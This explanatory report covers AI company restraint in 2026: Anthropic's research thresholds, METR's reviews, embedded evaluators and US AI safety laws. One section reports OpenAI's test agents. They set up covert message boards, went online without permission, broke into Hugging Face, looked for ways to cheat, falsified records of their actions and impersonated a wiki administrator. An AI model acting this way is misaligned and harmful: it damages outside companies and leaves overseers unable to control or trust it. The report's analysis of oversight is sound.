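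In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unsure how much the model helped find flaws in practice. The restriction therefore probably provided some protection, but it also brought Anthropic publicity and a reason to work closely with important customers.

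None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic's leaders restricted the model on their own judgment, so the case is good evidence that executives can hold back a release but weak evidence that written rules make them do it. The restriction lasted only about two months, and it limited outsiders' use of the model, not the training of new ones.

### When models outgrow the tests

Anthropic's thresholds can restrain it only if someone can tell when a model crosses one. This has become hardest to tell for the automation of research, where Claude now passes most of the tests Anthropic built. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that model, partly to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

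Its risk report that month concluded that the chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely" and the result would have looked reassuring.

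Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never given a direct answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but thought staff might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out the threshold.

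METR's more basic objection to the argument was that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger of such a speedup.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Those months of use reassured METR in May, but they could not have helped Anthropic decide in February whether to release the model. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. At that stage Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it.

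Anthropic's next attempt, its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, set out a much longer argument about sabotage and included a review of it by Claude. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic conceded several objections without changing its conclusions, and thought it odd to leave hacking out of the main dangers. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review.

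The August report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed at a factor of two if AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A factor of two means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, which would multiply the measure in that example by about 76. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2.

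In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition on July 8, a week before the date the report covered, making clear that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

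METR published a broader study on the same day, after months of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

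Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason in a race, but the redactions limit what Amodei's third mechanism, public analysis of risk, can achieve, since better evidence about how AI speeds up research is also likely to be more useful to competitors.

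On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The announcement appeared in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued if a prospectus misleads investors, so securities law may have done more than the voluntary policy to prompt this disclosure. Between late October and early November, Anthropic had also replaced a warning that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards with an admission that this had already happened.

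Version 2.2 called for a halt if a research threshold was crossed without the required safeguards. The current version calls for the security projects, logging, tests and reviewed reports in the last row of the table, and for a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. Anthropic grades its own progress on several of these plans. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, it marked its goal of better internal safeguard testing as complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the people it pays to find flaws.

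Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's scaling policy allowed the pause, but the published plans for the research threshold did not require it.

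## The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and evaluators with inside access

Outsiders can rarely respond to a danger that only a company's staff have seen unless the company shares evidence of it. Carlsmith lists sharing such evidence among the ways companies can promote restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to do so after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

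### What OpenAI knew and when it told others

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and told them to break into practice software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Instead of giving up, agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, got onto the internet without permission and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

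The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers but expected a check on their methods to disqualify them, and OpenAI ran no such check. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most kept going anyway. A few considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

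Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. Their staff closed the gap they had found and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

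Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, although Hugging Face had discovered it first.

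Two days from alarm to announcement is quick, but Hugging Face had already published its account and was investigating, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its own part secret. OpenAI seems to have been slower to disclose another incident, in which no victim was asking questions. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki to swap messages about their tasks, and in late May some of them impersonated the wiki's administrator. The public learned of this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). Two incidents are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that outside detection matters a great deal.

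The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its report on August 26 and included the embarrassing fact about late May.

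### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August, instead of the two they had planned. At first they worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

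Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had achieved things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications, all easy to spot. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, Wijk and colleagues found, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had described models trying to steal test solutions.

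The Decoder reported that METR had set out in July what a proper investigation of such an incident would require. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators got.

| What METR said it would need | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
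| Complete records of the agents' activity | About 1,300 records, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI made its most reassuring claims about these subjects. It said the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, and that its normal product settings could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. The investigators did not check either claim, though both may be true.

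The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had six days, which left little time to check.

In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The pause restrained training itself, but OpenAI had announced it before METR published anything.

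The investigation had more influence outside OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei named the incident as one of two things that had convinced him AI companies must slow down, and he linked to METR's report.

### Evaluators who work like employees

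Amodei wrote in the same essay that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and linked to the company's account of incidents during hacking tests. Defense One (2026) also refers to July breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had already admitted to a much more serious incident when Amodei wrote, so reminding readers of Anthropic's incidents probably did the company little harm. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

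His first proposal was that each company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals.

Inside access differs greatly from ordinary testing. Shortly before Amodei's essay, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. An evaluator in that position has to know what to ask for, whereas one who can use the company's internal tools may find a problem that nobody thought to mention.

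Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people could use internal systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment team. They also received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic said it was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

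Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is useful for understanding the evaluators' access but misleading about their power. Bank supervisors can demand records and order changes, and banks can't choose them or send them away. METR can only ask questions, give advice and publish. But it does publish its findings, while bank supervisors usually keep theirs about individual banks confidential.

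Other companies' known arrangements with METR are narrower. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot assessment of internal agents in early 2026, and OpenAI allowed the six-day investigation, but these were projects with a set purpose rather than a continuing presence. Companies that signed a White House accord in September promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but an auditor can have much less access than an employee.

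Part of an embedded evaluator's job is compliance review, or checking whether a company did what it said it would do. A reviewer can check a definite promise fairly well, such as a promise to log all critical development work, but a promise to keep risk low is much harder to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of auditing and verification is less developed than discussion of it suggests. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company could therefore pass a compliance review and still be dangerous.

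### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR's study of research at Anthropic in October 2026 shows what deeper access can add. METR staff began work there on August 12, a month before Amodei's public commitment, and stayed eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

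The main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' general ability across many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

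METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. The acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes too, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9.

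Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In the private version of the August risk report, Anthropic was less sure than in the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism no outsider could have made without access to the private version.

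### Who pays and who controls the text

METR took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for these two investigations, but it did accept free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI case. METR says on its website that companies have also provided access and credits for its other research. It therefore has no fee to lose, but much of its work would be harder if companies stopped cooperating. Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it assesses.

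The companies' control over METR's publications has varied from one project to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Remove anything that was not already public | OpenAI limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to 30 and removed details of how it had trained and used the main model |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final version |
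| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Block publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Remove anything that was not already public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but used it least there. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had seen only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they had few secrets to reveal. By November, METR had seen far more material, and much more of it was sensitive. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but the public may still see only their conclusions.

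Giving up the power to block publication is still an important concession, because readers then learn of a bad verdict even if the company removes details. In November METR could also disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

An evaluator may also soften its own report because it wants companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. One critic blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies refused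 to grant them.

Anthropic's offer was voluntary, and the company has already weakened other voluntary commitments. If it withdrew METR's access, the public would probably notice, and customers and legislators might reasonably suspect that it had something to hide. That gives METR some protection, but less against gradual obstruction, such as answering questions slowly or leaving the evaluators out of meetings.

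Employees may hold back too, even if their managers tell them to cooperate. In a study with about fifteen interviews, colleagues might guess who said what. An employee who owns shares may not want to supply the evidence that delays a model. SB 53 may not protect someone who confides in a METR evaluator, since it covers only reports to the authorities and certain colleagues. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but Wijk's team had asked to speak to people investigating the incident, who probably had less to fear than anyone who had missed the earlier signs.

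Six evaluators also cannot monitor much of what happens at an AI company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, of which people review about 50. A statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organizations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to do all the assessments that companies and governments request. Evaluators will have to rely on AI for most of the reading and will face the same problems that METR had at OpenAI.

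### Why companies share evidence or withhold it

A company has several selfish reasons to disclose a danger. It can explain the incident before someone else does, and it may gain a reputation for honesty. Hutchins suspected OpenAI of believing that any publicity is good publicity, because a model that can break into another company is also impressive. Evidence of danger can also persuade rivals and governments to accept limits that the company would not accept alone.

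Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold information, and Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions in November. A detailed account of a hack might also teach attackers something useful. Sharing secrets with an evaluator adds another place where thieves could steal them, and METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

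Liability also gives companies a reason to stay silent. Hutchins pointed out that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, and that it is unclear how the law applies to AI agents. If a court had to decide whether OpenAI had been careless, the company's admission that one of its teams saw warning signs in late May would help the other side. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it anyway, although a lawsuit might have uncovered the same fact later.

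Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while a failed attempt to hide it would cost $200 million. A company that cared only about money would disclose if it thought the chance of discovery was above 25%. That chance is high when the victim is another technology company that has already found the intruder, and much lower when agents misbehave on a neglected wiki or inside the company's own network. Embedded evaluators who can report incidents would raise the chance of discovery in all these cases.

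But the company could avoid both drawbacks by not looking for problems in the first place. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a framework in which METR asks developers to share more about their training methods and the abilities of their internal models, including unreleased ones. METR accepts that such a rule might discourage companies from looking for risks or might leak commercial secrets. It therefore proposes disclosing different things to different audiences, so that sensitive evidence could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI.

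Companies now choose what to measure as well as what to publish. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research complain that disclosure about the automation of AI research is voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. OpenAI reports that its research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more.

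Anthropic hopes evaluators can examine the secret evidence and give the public conclusions it can trust. Cotra, who wrote the September essay in a personal capacity, thinks researchers cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on judgments whose basis they cannot see. The argument over Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports this view. METR and Anthropic could see much of the same private data but were still unsure how to interpret it, and most researchers who might have helped had no access to it.

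## AI companies and safety laws in California, New York and Washington

Carlsmith thinks companies can promote restraint by supporting regulation as well as by sharing evidence of danger. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Washington have proposed a series of AI safety bills, and the companies have mostly been more supportive of those that required less of them.

### SB 1047 and the letter from company staff

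Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ calculations to train. Some duties would have applied before training began. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes one that required the developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

The developer would also have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and test it. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. If a breach caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later breach. For a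 model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million for the first breach and $300 million for a later one.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. In May 2023, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable models. The two positions are compatible, but OpenAI took little risk in asking for a law that Congress was unlikely to pass, whereas SB 1047 was close to passing. Meta objected that a developer who publishes a model can't control what others do with it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, called the bill a tough call but said California should probably pass it.

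Anthropic took a middle position, saying in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, and above all bar the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that the science was too new for officials to prescribe precautions, and that companies should choose their own and be liable if bad choices led to a catastrophe.

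Legislators removed the agency from the bill and greatly limited penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for, but much weaker for the disasters that worry Anthropic most. A company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can lose only $20 billion, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. The state therefore needs the power to act before harm on that scale occurs.

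In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for them. The signatories who worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employers on a pending bill, which is riskier than signing a general statement about AI. But the signatories were a small fraction of the five companies' staff, and they didn't threaten to do anything if Newsom ignored them.

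Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. The state Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1, and the Assembly had passed the amended version 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could create a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (The Hill). But the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also thought such "stringent" rules could burden California's leading AI companies in a global race, and that concern better explains both decisions.

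### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Outside reviewers of the group's draft included Helen Toner, who had lost her seat on OpenAI's board in 2023.

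In their report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and independent evaluators would check the companies' claims. They also advised legislators to make it possible to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill, mainly about whistleblowers. After the report came out in June, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The final law doesn't require independent evaluation, so it relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Still, the report probably did a lot to get the bill signed, because Newsom could hardly dismiss ideas as reckless when his own advisers, including a critic of the bill he had vetoed, had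 recommended them.

New York legislators were working on a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which changed considerably between passage and its final text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million and using over 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models using over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 |
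| Main duty | Write and follow a safety plan, test models and be able to shut them down | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models | Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
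| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 could have stopped a release and imposed conditions on training, while SB 53 regulates procedures, mostly ones that companies choose for themselves. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the largest fine would have been $300 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53. The risk of a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company's decision about whether to delay a valuable product.

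Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law, and that SB 53 would require what it and other frontier developers already did. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had written to Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. Google gave no prominent endorsement, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps fund, opposed the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. xAI took no prominent part.

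### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. When legislators passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes disagreed, saying the bill did not apply to small companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill. At one point she proposed replacing almost all of its text with that of SB 53. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the largest fine by 90%. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

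OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Legislators in two states had now voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors had removed the ban. Few people were following the details, so the governors didn't have to answer to voters for the decision, but they did have to worry that companies might invest elsewhere.

### What officials have enforced

SB 1047 never took effect and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so as of December 2026 SB 53 is the only one of the three that is enforceable. In its best-known test so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated high-risk for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently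 for long periods, and that the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous.

The public can see little of what officials do with SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. There may therefore be reports and inquiries that the public doesn't know about.

It is also debatable whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody died or was injured in this case. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified records might qualify, but a lawyer could easily argue that they were too crude to show such a risk.

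### Preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Amodei argued publicly against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

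Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". On frontier safety, however, state laws are so far quite uniform, since Hochul's changes brought New York's law close to California's. California also has a special claim to regulate, because many of the companies are based there. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 1047, counted 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list as Californian (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

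Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a federal draft that appeared soon afterwards built on that requirement. This is a good argument against early preemption, because Congress would not have had the Illinois requirement to build on if it had banned state AI laws in 2025.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about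 the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding their own rules on outside audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this clause is aimed at. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

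### Federal bills that could stop development

The FRONTIER Act would replace those state laws with substantial federal requirements. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. It would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. With revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, it would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time. METR has that kind of access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. However, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to please the developer. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent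 enough.

The act would also let the government stop training. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

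Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might be willing to pay. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives can't pass a criminal conviction on to shareholders.

These powers are for emergencies, so they would not slow a race in which each model seemed acceptable on its own but the companies together were moving too fast. The thresholds are another weakness. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, officials could raise the number of computing operations that brings a developer under the act, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If better methods let companies build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the act would not cover those models.

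Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

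Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strongest restraint, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

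*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may cover more systems than its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, intend. It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say current models already do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. OpenAI's agents had already falsified records in July. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would have to apply the text as written.

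Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill under their own names. Company staff had backed a bill to regulate their employers' work in 2024, but the new bill, which only a few endorsed, would halt much of that work. Even some outside campaigners would not go that far, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach".

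None of these bills had passed by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in a House committee in September. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

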